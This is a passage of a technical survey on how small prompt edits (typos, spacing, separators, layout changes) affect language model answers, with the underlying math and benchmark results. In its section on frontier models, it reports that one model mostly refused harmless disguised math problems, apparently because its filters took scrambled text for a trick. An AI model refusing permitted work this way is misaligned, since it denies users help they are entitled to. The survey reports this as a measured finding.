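# How smooth language model behavior is under small input edits

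## What counts as a small edit and a smooth response

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. It produces answers, programs and translations by repeating that computation. Users phrase the same request in many ways, with typing errors, stray spaces and odd formatting, and they usually expect the same answer each time but don't always get it. Researchers call this dependence on the details of the prompt "prompt sensitivity". They often study it with the mathematics of smoothness. Loosely, a function is smooth if a small change in its input makes only a small change in its output.

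Smoothness matters for more than convenience. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a refusal that disappears when somebody adds a comma is of little use. Several techniques for explaining a model, steering it or proving properties of it also assume some kind of smoothness.

A small edit is a change of a few characters or tokens in the input, whether or not it changes the meaning. A meaning-preserving edit is a small edit or a paraphrase that leaves the correct response unchanged. A flip occurs when an edit changes a discrete outcome, such as the chosen answer or the decision to refuse.

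### From characters to generated text

A program called a tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "The doctor did not approve the drug. Did the doctor approve it?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most models use byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes this algorithm as starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pair in a large body of text into a new token. It then applies these merges in the same order to any new text. The same text therefore always yields the same tokens, although many other token sequences would decode to it.

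An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and from here on the computation is arithmetic on real numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass such vectors along. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the vector that runs through the stack at each token position. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update as a plain sum:

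next state = current state + attention output + MLP output

The value of any internal vector on a given input is an activation. At the last position, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and the gap between the two highest is the logit margin. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

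A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and runs the network again, so each choice becomes input for all later ones. Even a tiny difference can make two answers diverge. In an experiment in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), adding up to two spaces before or after a prompt led to very different documents.

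Sampling also makes sensitivity harder to measure. Two runs on the same prompt can differ, so comparing a single answer from each prompt cannot separate the effect of the edit from chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare distributions. They sample many answers to the original prompt and many to the edited one, then test whether answers resemble each other less across the two groups than within the original group.

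### Measures of distance between prompts

The most literal measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. It can be counted in characters or in tokens, and the choice can change which of two edits is smaller. Deleting " not" from the example prompt takes four character edits, and typing "doctro" for "doctor" takes two. In tokens, the deletion can be the smaller edit, because it removes a single token in most vocabularies, while the typo can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares tokenizers, uses the same typo as an example and finds that such noise tends to degrade performance more for tokenizers with whole-word tokens.

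Neither count measures how much an edit changes the meaning. Deleting "not" from the example changes the correct answer from no to yes, so a model whose output barely changed would be wrong. A complete rewording ("The physician withheld approval of the medicine") takes dozens of edits but doesn't change the answer. Stability under small edits is therefore desirable only when the edits preserve meaning.

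Spaces often have no meaning in program code, but adding one can change the tokens a model receives. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) inserted a space between a dot and the word "factorial". The tokens changed from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial", and the model's translation of the program went from wrong to right. Average accuracy is a poor measure of stability partly because edits that fix answers offset edits that break them. *TokDrift* also reports the share of affected inputs on which correctness flips in either direction, which was about 6% for the strongest model tested.

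A different approach measures distance between vectors. Rauba and colleagues define the smallest possible change to a token as a swap with its nearest neighbor in embedding space. This is sensible, but the same distance can take in many neighbors around one token and few around another. If embeddings lay on a smooth, gently curved surface, the number of tokens within a given radius of any token would grow at a regular rate as the radius widened. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* and found tokens in GPT-2, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia for which it fails. They also predict less stable responses to prompts containing these tokens, but they infer this from their theory and tested only the embedding vectors.

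Distances deeper in the network do not follow meaning closely either. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how far different edits to open-ended instructions moved the internal vectors of Qwen1.5-4B. Keyboard typos moved them furthest, changes to spacing, case and punctuation came second, and synonym replacements moved them least. Their explanation is again tokenization, since a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens intact while a typo breaks some up. They tested only models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the largest models.

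### Slopes and bounds

Given a distance, one can ask how steep the response is. Write f(x) for some output of the network, say the log probability of a particular next token, as a function of the embeddings x. The gradient ∇f(x) collects the rates at which f changes as each coordinate of x moves by itself:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

It points in the direction of steepest increase. For a small step δ, the first-order Taylor approximation estimates the new output from the gradient alone:

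f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

That is, the change in output is roughly slope times step. Local linearity is the property that this works well near x, so that

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·δ

and doubling the step roughly doubles the change. Every differentiable function has this property if the steps are small enough. What matters for language models is whether replacing one token with another is small enough, and nothing in the definition promises that it is.

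The Lipschitz constant gives a ceiling where the Taylor approximation gives an estimate. The global constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

L = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

No two inputs anywhere show a steeper response than L. The local constant asks the same near a single input:

L(x) = lim sup ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ as y approaches x

The local Lipschitz constant at x is the steepest response very close to x. For a differentiable function with a single output, it equals the length of the gradient. For several outputs, it equals the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all their partial derivatives. The global constant is the supremum of the local ones, so one very steep region makes it large, however rare that region is.

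The Lipschitz constant and the logit margin together give a lower bound on how far the input must move to flip the top output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard guarantee. If the logits have Lipschitz constant L and the top one leads by a margin m, then no perturbation of the input vector shorter than m/(√2·L) can change which output comes first. This bound increases with a larger margin or a smaller L. Determining L for a transformer is difficult.

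Liu and Chu similarly bound the change in log probability between two wordings by the length of the gradient times the distance between the wordings' internal vectors. In Llama 3.2-3B, that distance grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the bound allows large changes in the output. But the bound is guaranteed to hold only for the linear part of the change. Liu and Chu drop the remainder because they take the two prompts to be close together, which a distance of 70 makes questionable. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

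All of these formulas need perturbations that can be made arbitrarily small, which token edits cannot be. Rauba and colleagues define a token's sensitivity as the change in the output distribution divided by the size of the perturbation, in the limit as that size goes to zero, but point out that no such perturbations exist in text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead defines a Lipschitz constant over edit distance for convolutional text classifiers. For a yes-or-no behavior, though, the global version of that constant is almost uninformative. A chain of single-character edits connects any two prompts, so if a model refuses one and answers the other, at least one edit along the chain must flip the decision. The constant is therefore exactly 1 for every model that refuses some prompts and not others. It is more useful to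 ask where these flips occur and how often ordinary text comes near them.

### A continuous network with a discrete choice at the end

A standard transformer's output probabilities change continuously with its input embeddings. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that the last position's final vector is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings, provided that the MLP uses a smooth activation function such as GELU. Real-analytic is a strong form of smoothness, meaning that the function equals its Taylor series near every point. The paper also proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors, so practically every edit changes this vector, though the change can be far too small to matter.

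Quantization, the rounding of a network's numbers to save memory, breaks the smoothness. So does the sparse mixture of experts, a design common among the largest models, in which a router scores a set of subnetworks ("experts") for each token and runs only the k with the highest scores. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that the map is smooth as long as the chosen set stays the same and jumps where the k-th and the next score tie. At the tie the two experts carry equal weight, so the jump equals that weight times the difference between their outputs. Exact ties have zero volume in the input space, but the inputs close to a tie have nonzero volume, and a tiny change to one of them can swap one expert for another.

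Even in a network without such jumps, choosing the top token introduces one. Suppose the top two tokens are "Yes" and "No", with logits of 2.00 and 1.98. Counting only these two, "Yes" has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.02)), or about 50.5%. If an edit lowers the logit of "Yes" by 0.03 relative to that of "No", this probability falls to about 49.8%. Under sampling, the edit changes seven or eight answers in a thousand, while under greedy decoding it changes every answer from "Yes" to "No".

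The Taylor approximation predicts the change in probability almost exactly here. The slope of a two-way probability p with respect to the logit gap is p(1 − p), which is close to 0.25 in this case. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.03 gives a fall of 0.0075, within a millionth of the true value. The two-way softmax is steepest near a tie, but even there its slope is modest. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the probabilities never move by more than half as much as the logits. The greedy choice has no such limit because it is a step function, which stays constant until a different token becomes the most probable. A "discontinuity" in a language model's behavior usually means either a flip of this kind or a change that is continuous but very steep.

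### Typical edits, worst edits and internal perturbations

Claims about smoothness concern typical edits, worst-case edits, or direct changes to embeddings or activations, and evidence about one kind is weak evidence about the others. Studies of typical edits apply many ordinary changes and report the average or median effect. Studies of worst-case edits search an allowed set for the most damaging change, so their results depend on the set and, unless the search is exhaustive, on how good the search was. Direct changes to embeddings or activations may put the network into states that no text produces.

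A model can seem smooth when judged only by the median edit, yet respond sharply to the worst one. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) split a single token into two without changing any characters of the text. They did this at each of the 526 positions in twenty sentences where the vocabulary of OLMo-2-7B allowed it, and measured how the probability of a target continuation changed. The median split lowered the continuation's log-probability by 0.11 nats, which reduced its probability by about a tenth, and 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely. The worst split lowered the log-probability by 4.02 nats, which reduced the probability to less than a fiftieth of its original value.

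Responses to internal perturbations show a similar spread. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) added small random noise to the embeddings of mathematics, science and coding prompts, then compared the shift in the next-token distribution with the change in the log probability of a fixed continuation. A straight-line fit gave a ratio of about 0.04, while the 95th percentile of the individual ratios was about 1.5. The paper takes this as support for assuming Lipschitz continuity, but a Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio, and the 95th percentile excludes the top 5% of cases. Random noise on embeddings also doesn't represent typing errors well, and it represents words chosen by an attacker even less well.

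Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts the model's behavior in a chosen direction, almost surely moves the model's internal state to a point that no prompt produces. This is because prompts are countable, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space. The theorem rules out only exact matches. A prompt could in principle come close to the steered state, and in a continuous network that might be enough to reproduce the behavior. On three open-weight models, they tried to reconstruct matching prompts from steered activations and to imitate the steering with long series of examples in the prompt, but the internal states stayed far apart. Text might still cause the same behavior by another internal route, and only tests on actual prompts can settle whether it does.

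## How often ordinary edits change the answer

Much of the early evidence that harmless edits matter came from changing the layout of prompts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that puts the same prompt into many layouts. It can change the capitalization of a label such as "Passage", the punctuation after the label, the spacing between fields or the numbering of list items. For each task, it searches for the layouts that give a model its highest and lowest accuracy. The spread is the difference between those accuracies. With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points.

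A spread is the gap between two extremes, so it grows as one tries more layouts, and most layout changes affect the score far less. The spread still matters when comparing models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one layout, switching to a different layout put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another, so there was no neutral layout to use as a standard.

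Many test prompts are "few-shot", meaning that they show the model some solved examples, divided by a separator, before the real question. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the separator, testing 30 characters that included the comma, the number sign and the line break. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" between the examples and 33% with "?".

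That 46-point gap is due more to the question mark than to separators in general. GPT-4o averaged 69% over the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spreads for the three small models were only 6, 2 and 10 points. Naming the separator in the prompt helped a great deal in some cases. It raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 30% to 58%, which suggests that the model had often failed to detect where one example ended and the next began.

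### Flips behind a stable average

Accuracy can stay almost level while many individual answers change. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 text edits and reports early results from applying it to the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. One edit, which swaps words that people often confuse, such as "off" for "of", lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.85 points but changed around fifty answers on each model. One model correctly picked wind for "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" but switched to snow when "of" became "off".

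The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that an edit breaks b answers (right to wrong) and repairs r answers (wrong to right) among n questions. Then

change in accuracy = (r − b) / n

flip rate = (r + b) / n

If all fifty changes were between right and wrong, the flip rate was about 4.3%, and a fall of 0.85 points means that the edit broke about thirty answers and repaired about twenty. The average shows only the net loss of about ten. In Li and colleagues' experiments on program code, repairs also offset breakages.

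Other edits in Tran's preview had larger average effects. Realistic typos lowered scores by 2.3 points, stretched letters ("isss") by 1.9, and doubled spaces by only 0.3. Still, a doubled space made one model change its example of an opaque object from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Tran chose the twelve published examples to illustrate the problem, so they show that such flips happen but not how common they are. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the two versions of each question as equal in meaning.

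### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models and several open ones (models whose weights anyone can download) on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It grouped its edits by the part of the prompt they change, took the most damaging edit in each group, and averaged the loss of accuracy over the benchmarks. The table gives these averages in percentage points.

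| Model | Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | Padding at the start and end | Added personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Edits inside words lowered every model's performance by similar amounts. Padding, which means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, greatly lowered the small Llama model's performance but hardly affected the commercial models. Paraphrases had little effect except on GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. As Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, the paraphrases may be an easy test because GPT-4o wrote them, and language models tend to paraphrase in standard wording.

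The table shows the worst edit in each group, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit. Ordinary typos lower Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2%. That is still enough to matter on a leaderboard where models are a point or two apart, and in 63% of cases a single type of edit changed how the models ranked.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, corrupted one character in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of a prompt's words, either by replacing it with the character on a neighboring key or by swapping it with the next character. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the prompt but leave its words intact. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks.

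Average accuracy fell steadily from 74% on clean prompts to below 40% when 30% of the words had a typo. Adding fillers made almost no difference, whatever the rate. Accuracy averaged over thousands of questions therefore changes fairly smoothly with the number of typos, although each individual answer is either right or wrong and changes in a single step.

The losses were largest in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, typos in a tenth of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 85% to 71% when they were wrong keys and to 57% when they were swapped characters. With fillers, accuracy was 84%. Like Liu and Chu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to tokenization, and they add that the model's attention shifts toward the pieces of a broken word. But in a test with Llama-3.3-70B on 100 GSM8K problems, simulated scanning errors broke up more words than swapped characters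 did and still lowered accuracy less, from 95% on clean text to 91%, compared with 79% for the swaps. Their explanation for the difference is that scanning errors produce pieces the model has often seen.

The effect of a typo depends heavily on what it hits. Among GSM8K problems that the four small models had solved on clean prompts, swapped characters made the answer wrong in 77% of the cases where they hit a number and in 33% of the others. But swapping digits can change the problem itself. If 48 apples become 84, the correct answer changes too, so a model may have solved the edited problem correctly and still been marked wrong. Some of the loss in arithmetic therefore isn't fragility, and the 33% is the better guide to how meaning-preserving typos affect small models on such problems.

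### Conflicting results for frontier models

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, one of the leading models of early 2026, with its reasoning switched off ("standard") and with high reasoning effort ("thinking"). On clean prompts the two modes scored nearly the same, 90.8% and 90.5%. Wrong-key typos in a tenth of the words lowered the standard mode's score by 9.3 points and the thinking mode's by 14.7. Swapped characters lowered them by 5.0 and 8.7 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage because early misreadings spread through a longer chain of steps.

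*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression of the same model. The researchers took problems from AIME, a difficult American math competition, and disguised them in 13 ways. One method reverses the order of the words, another interleaves two problems letter by letter, and a third writes the text along a zigzag path through a grid. Although these changes are far more drastic than a few typos, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models lost about half or more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to work on the disguised problems.

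Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the edits. All 13 disguises are reversible, and the prompt gives the rule for undoing them wherever one is needed. GPT-5.4 also ran at its highest reasoning setting, so it could spend a long time deciphering the text. Typos come with no such rule, and if one changes a digit, the model can't recover the original number by reasoning. Changed digits could explain part of the 23 points that GPT-5.4's thinking mode lost to swapped characters on GSM8K, but not the equally large loss to wrong-key typos on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene and numbers seldom matter.

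Sample size is another reason for caution. The GPT-5.4 experiment used 100 questions per benchmark, and an accuracy of about 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between the two modes also reversed on one of the four benchmarks, PIQA, which tests physical common sense. Wrong-key typos lowered accuracy there by 8 points in the thinking mode and 16 in the standard mode. In the same set of experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42% to 50% with wrong-key typos when it had to answer without showing its work, which was probably chance. The claim that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile is therefore plausible but weakly supported. Golikov and colleagues drew eight answers per problem for each disguise, which averages out much of the randomness in the answers, but their two years of AIME contain only 60 distinct problems.

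The benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so Claude's 52% mainly reflects flips between answering and refusing and is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety filters misclassify scrambled text as an attempt to trick the model, but they didn't test this.

Even among models that do answer, accuracy depends on how the text is disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text snaked through the grid row by row and 65% when the same text ran column by column. Qwen3-30B solved 16% and about 1%, respectively. Robustness to one strange format therefore poorly predicts robustness to another, even a closely related one.

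### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt changes comes from how answers are scored. If the scoring program accepts only "B", it marks a correct answer wrong when the model writes "the second option". A different prompt may lead the model to write "B", which raises its measured accuracy even though its choice has not changed.

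Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve versions of the instructions for each. The versions differed in wording, in how they labeled the options and in how they asked for a reply, while the questions stayed the same. The researchers then scored the models with two kinds of method. The conventional methods look for an answer in a fixed format or, for multiple-choice questions, take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the alternative, another language model judges whether the model's written reply matches the correct answer in meaning.

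On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% depending on the instructions when the conventional method ranked its options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point, and the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a conventional scorer that recognizes equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's, so any sensible scoring method seems to be enough for stable results.

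This is strong evidence against taking large spreads at face value, and may apply to part of the effect Su and colleagues found for separators. Sclar and colleagues likewise found larger spreads when they required the first words of the output to match the expected answer than when they ranked the options. But the objection concerns only average accuracy under reworded instructions, and Hua and colleagues did not add typos to the questions.

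Individual answers also changed between right and wrong when humans did the scoring. Hua and colleagues had annotators judge the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve versions of the instructions. The replies were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge, and only 52% on the much harder science questions of GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues read these numbers as a sign of stability, but more than a quarter of the questions received both right and wrong answers.

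Requiring agreement across twelve versions is a strict test. The study also reports a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.81 over all the questions. With only two categories, right and wrong, that kappa implies that two randomly chosen versions disagree on at most about 9% of questions. All of the study's results are compatible with a flip rate of a few percent per edit.

Rigid answer matching cannot explain Tran's flips, because the model in those tests writes no answer for a program to misread. The score depends only on which of the given options has the highest probability. Hua and colleagues also criticize this kind of ranking, because it can miss what a model would have written. That criticism has more force when the instructions or option labels change. Tran edited only the question and kept the options identical down to the byte, so any awkwardness in their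 format was present both before and after the edit. The flips are real changes in the model's ranking, but they don't prove that a user would have read a different answer. The top two options may have been nearly tied, and a written reply can depend on more than this ranking.

Format alone can change a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) varied the option labels and punctuation in 48 ways while rotating the order of the options and disabling random sampling. LLaVA-OV's accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between two formats, and failures to follow instructions did not explain the overall pattern. Tokenization was again part of the cause. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the plain token "A" never appears in the prompt, although the model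 has to answer with it. Gemma-3's tokenizer kept the labels whole in every format, and its accuracy varied the least.

### Rerunning the same prompt

Every flip rate needs a control, which is how often the answer changes when the same prompt is run twice. Rauba and colleagues compare answers within and between prompts to provide this control. The calculation is short for right-or-wrong answers.

Suppose that a model samples its answers and gets a question right with probability p on the original prompt and q on the edited one. If we take one answer to each, the chance that exactly one of them is right is

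p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of the original prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the edited prompt disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rerun rates from the first expression leaves

(p − q)²

If the chance of a correct answer is p = 0.8 on the original prompt and q = 0.6 on the edited one, the two answers disagree 44% of the time. Reruns of a single prompt disagree 40% of the time on average, so subtracting that rate leaves 4 percentage points for the edit, even though it lowered the chance of a correct answer by 20 points. The raw flip rate exaggerates the effect of an edit, while the corrected rate can make a substantial effect look tiny. With sampled answers, it is better to run each prompt many times and compare p with q directly.

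Greedy decoding avoids most of this problem. With it, p and q are each 0 or 1, so reruns agree and every flip comes from the edit, except that rounding errors can make two runs of the same prompt differ. A rerun is therefore still a useful check. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, and Tran's ranking of options involves no sampling.

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, which affects their most striking statistic. They split the variance in correctness into two parts:

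total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The within-question part measures how much a model's correctness varies across versions of the same question. If the model is right in a share s of the versions, that question contributes s(1 − s). For some models this part made up as much as half of the total. Random sampling also contributes to it, so a model whose answers varied only by chance would seem sensitive to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound on the effect of the edits. The bound is probably closer to the true effect for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature zero (a setting that approximates greedy decoding), than for a model that samples.

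The missing control matters most for reasoning models, because they write thousands of tokens before they answer and two runs can diverge at any of them. Repeated runs of the clean and misspelled prompts would show how much of the gap between GPT-5.4's two modes is noise.

### Whether larger models are less sensitive

Comparisons of small and large models of the same family give conflicting results, sometimes within a single paper. The table shows differences in accuracy in percentage points. For separators and image-question formats, the difference is the gap between the best and worst option. For the other edits, it is the accuracy lost under the worst edit in the group.

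| Study and test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, separators on MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B: 18.3 | Llama 3.1 70B: 16.1 |
| Su and colleagues, separators on CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B: 29.1 | Llama 3.1 70B: 40 |
| Romanou and colleagues, edits inside words | Llama 3.1 8B: 9.4 | Llama 3.1 70B: 7.1 |
| Romanou and colleagues, padding | Llama 3.1 8B: 21.6 | Llama 3.1 70B: 10.5 |
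| Rosenthal and colleagues, image-question formats | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: 9.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 32B: 2.7 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, image-question formats | Gemma 3 4B: 3.9 | Gemma 3 27B: 5.9 |

The larger model was steadier in four of the six rows. In one of the exceptions, Llama on CommonsenseQA, the small model may have been steadier because a bad separator could not lower its score much. It averaged only 30%, where guessing yields 20%, while the large model averaged 52%. Small Gemma's average was also low, at 34%.

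Size also seems to help more with some edits than with others. In the Llama family, greater size halved the damage from padding but reduced the damage from edits inside words by only a quarter. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, wrong-key typos hardly affected the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but swapped characters still lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points. Size explains even less across companies and generations. GPT-5 lost more to edits inside words than the open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, though GPT-5 was run at its minimal reasoning setting, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair.

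The most systematic evidence that size helps comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who examined 50 open models. Instead of counting changed answers, they measured how words combine to influence an answer. Let v be the model's score for the correct answer, expressed as log odds. For two words, the interaction is

I = v(both words) − v(first word only) − v(second word only) + v(neither word)

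where a mask replaces each missing word. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither does alone, and the interaction captures this joint effect. For a set S of more words, the same idea gives an alternating sum over all its subsets:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), over all subsets T of S

Qin and colleagues calculated the strong interactions for the same question in pairs of slightly different layouts. They divided each change by the average size of the two values, so the result lies between 0 (no change) and 2 (a reversed sign or an effect that vanishes). Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Within a family, larger models had lower values. So did models with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good replies.

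Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. This was true even when both types used about the same number of parameters per token. Qin and colleagues suggest that different layouts send a question to different experts. This explanation is consistent with the jumps that occur when a router's top choices are nearly tied.

Most strong interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved, even where the model's answer stayed the same. These changes don't imply that the answers are about to flip, because calculating the interactions requires running the model on text with many words masked, and the model may behave erratically on such text but not on normal prompts. The formula for an interaction among ten words also adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so slight shifts in each can add up to a large change in the result. This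 may partly explain why interactions among many words were the least stable.

Few-shot examples lowered the sensitivity of every model that Qin and colleagues tested with them, and most of the benefit usually came from the first example. Su and colleagues found that prompts with examples were extremely sensitive, but the two studies changed different things. Examples can make the task clearer and so reduce the influence of the layout around the question, but they also add separators, which can themselves affect the answer. Sclar and colleagues found that adding examples did not eliminate sensitivity to layout.

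### Opinions and facts

Researchers sometimes give language models political or social surveys and treat the replies as the model's views. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such replies are as stable as answers to factual questions. The study tested models from four open families on three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, including the World Values Survey. It measured consistency, the share of prompt versions that produce the model's most common answer to a question. All runs were at temperature zero.

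Average consistency was 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for opinion questions, but the gap depended heavily on the edit:

| Edit | Factual | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Opinion questions are less stable mainly when the order or format of the answer options changes. These changes accounted for about two thirds of the average gap. Replacing words with synonyms affected both kinds of question almost equally.

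The values for option order are surprisingly low, especially for questions with a correct answer. They would be too low if the analysis compared the letters the models chose instead of the options themselves, because choosing the same option under a different letter would then count as a changed answer. The gap in format is nearly as large and does not depend on which comparison was used.

Kamal and colleagues suggest that when a question has no correct answer, a model may treat the layout or the labels as a hint about how to respond. A small logit margin between "agree" and "disagree" would also make its answers unstable. If small margins are the cause, answers to hard factual questions should be unstable too. The human annotations collected by Hua and colleagues are consistent with this, since correctness varied much more often on GPQA Diamond than on the easier ARC-Challenge. The model's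 confidence may matter more than whether the question is about a fact or an opinion, but testing this would require comparing the two kinds of question at equal margins.

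## Mathematical limits on how fast a transformer's output can change

Experiments on prompts show how often answers flip, but only for the edits tested. Mathematical results can limit how much the output changes for every possible input, though these limits may be far above any change that occurs in practice. Researchers usually measure the effect of small changes to the vectors inside a network with the Lipschitz constant, and the effect of edits to a string of symbols with sensitivity, which is the number of single-symbol changes that would flip the output.

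### Attention and the slope of softmax

Attention is the hardest part of a transformer to bound. Given the vectors x₁, …, xₙ at n positions, an attention head uses three learned matrices to turn each vector into a query Qxᵢ, a key Kxᵢ and a value Vxᵢ. Position i compares its query with every key, converts the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

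sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) / √k

Pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Here k is the number of entries in a query. In models that generate text, a mask restricts each position to attending to itself and earlier positions. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their results.

The derivative of softmax shows how the weights p respond to the scores z:

∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j, and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise

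Raising one token's score increases its attention weight and reduces the other tokens' weights in proportion to their size. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much a small change in the scores can change the weights. The maximum ratio of the change in weights to the change in scores is highest when two tokens split the attention equally, where it reaches the limit of 1/2 that Nair proved. It is about 0.02 when one token has 99% of the weight and another has 1%, and 0.01 when a hundred tokens have equal weights.

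### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

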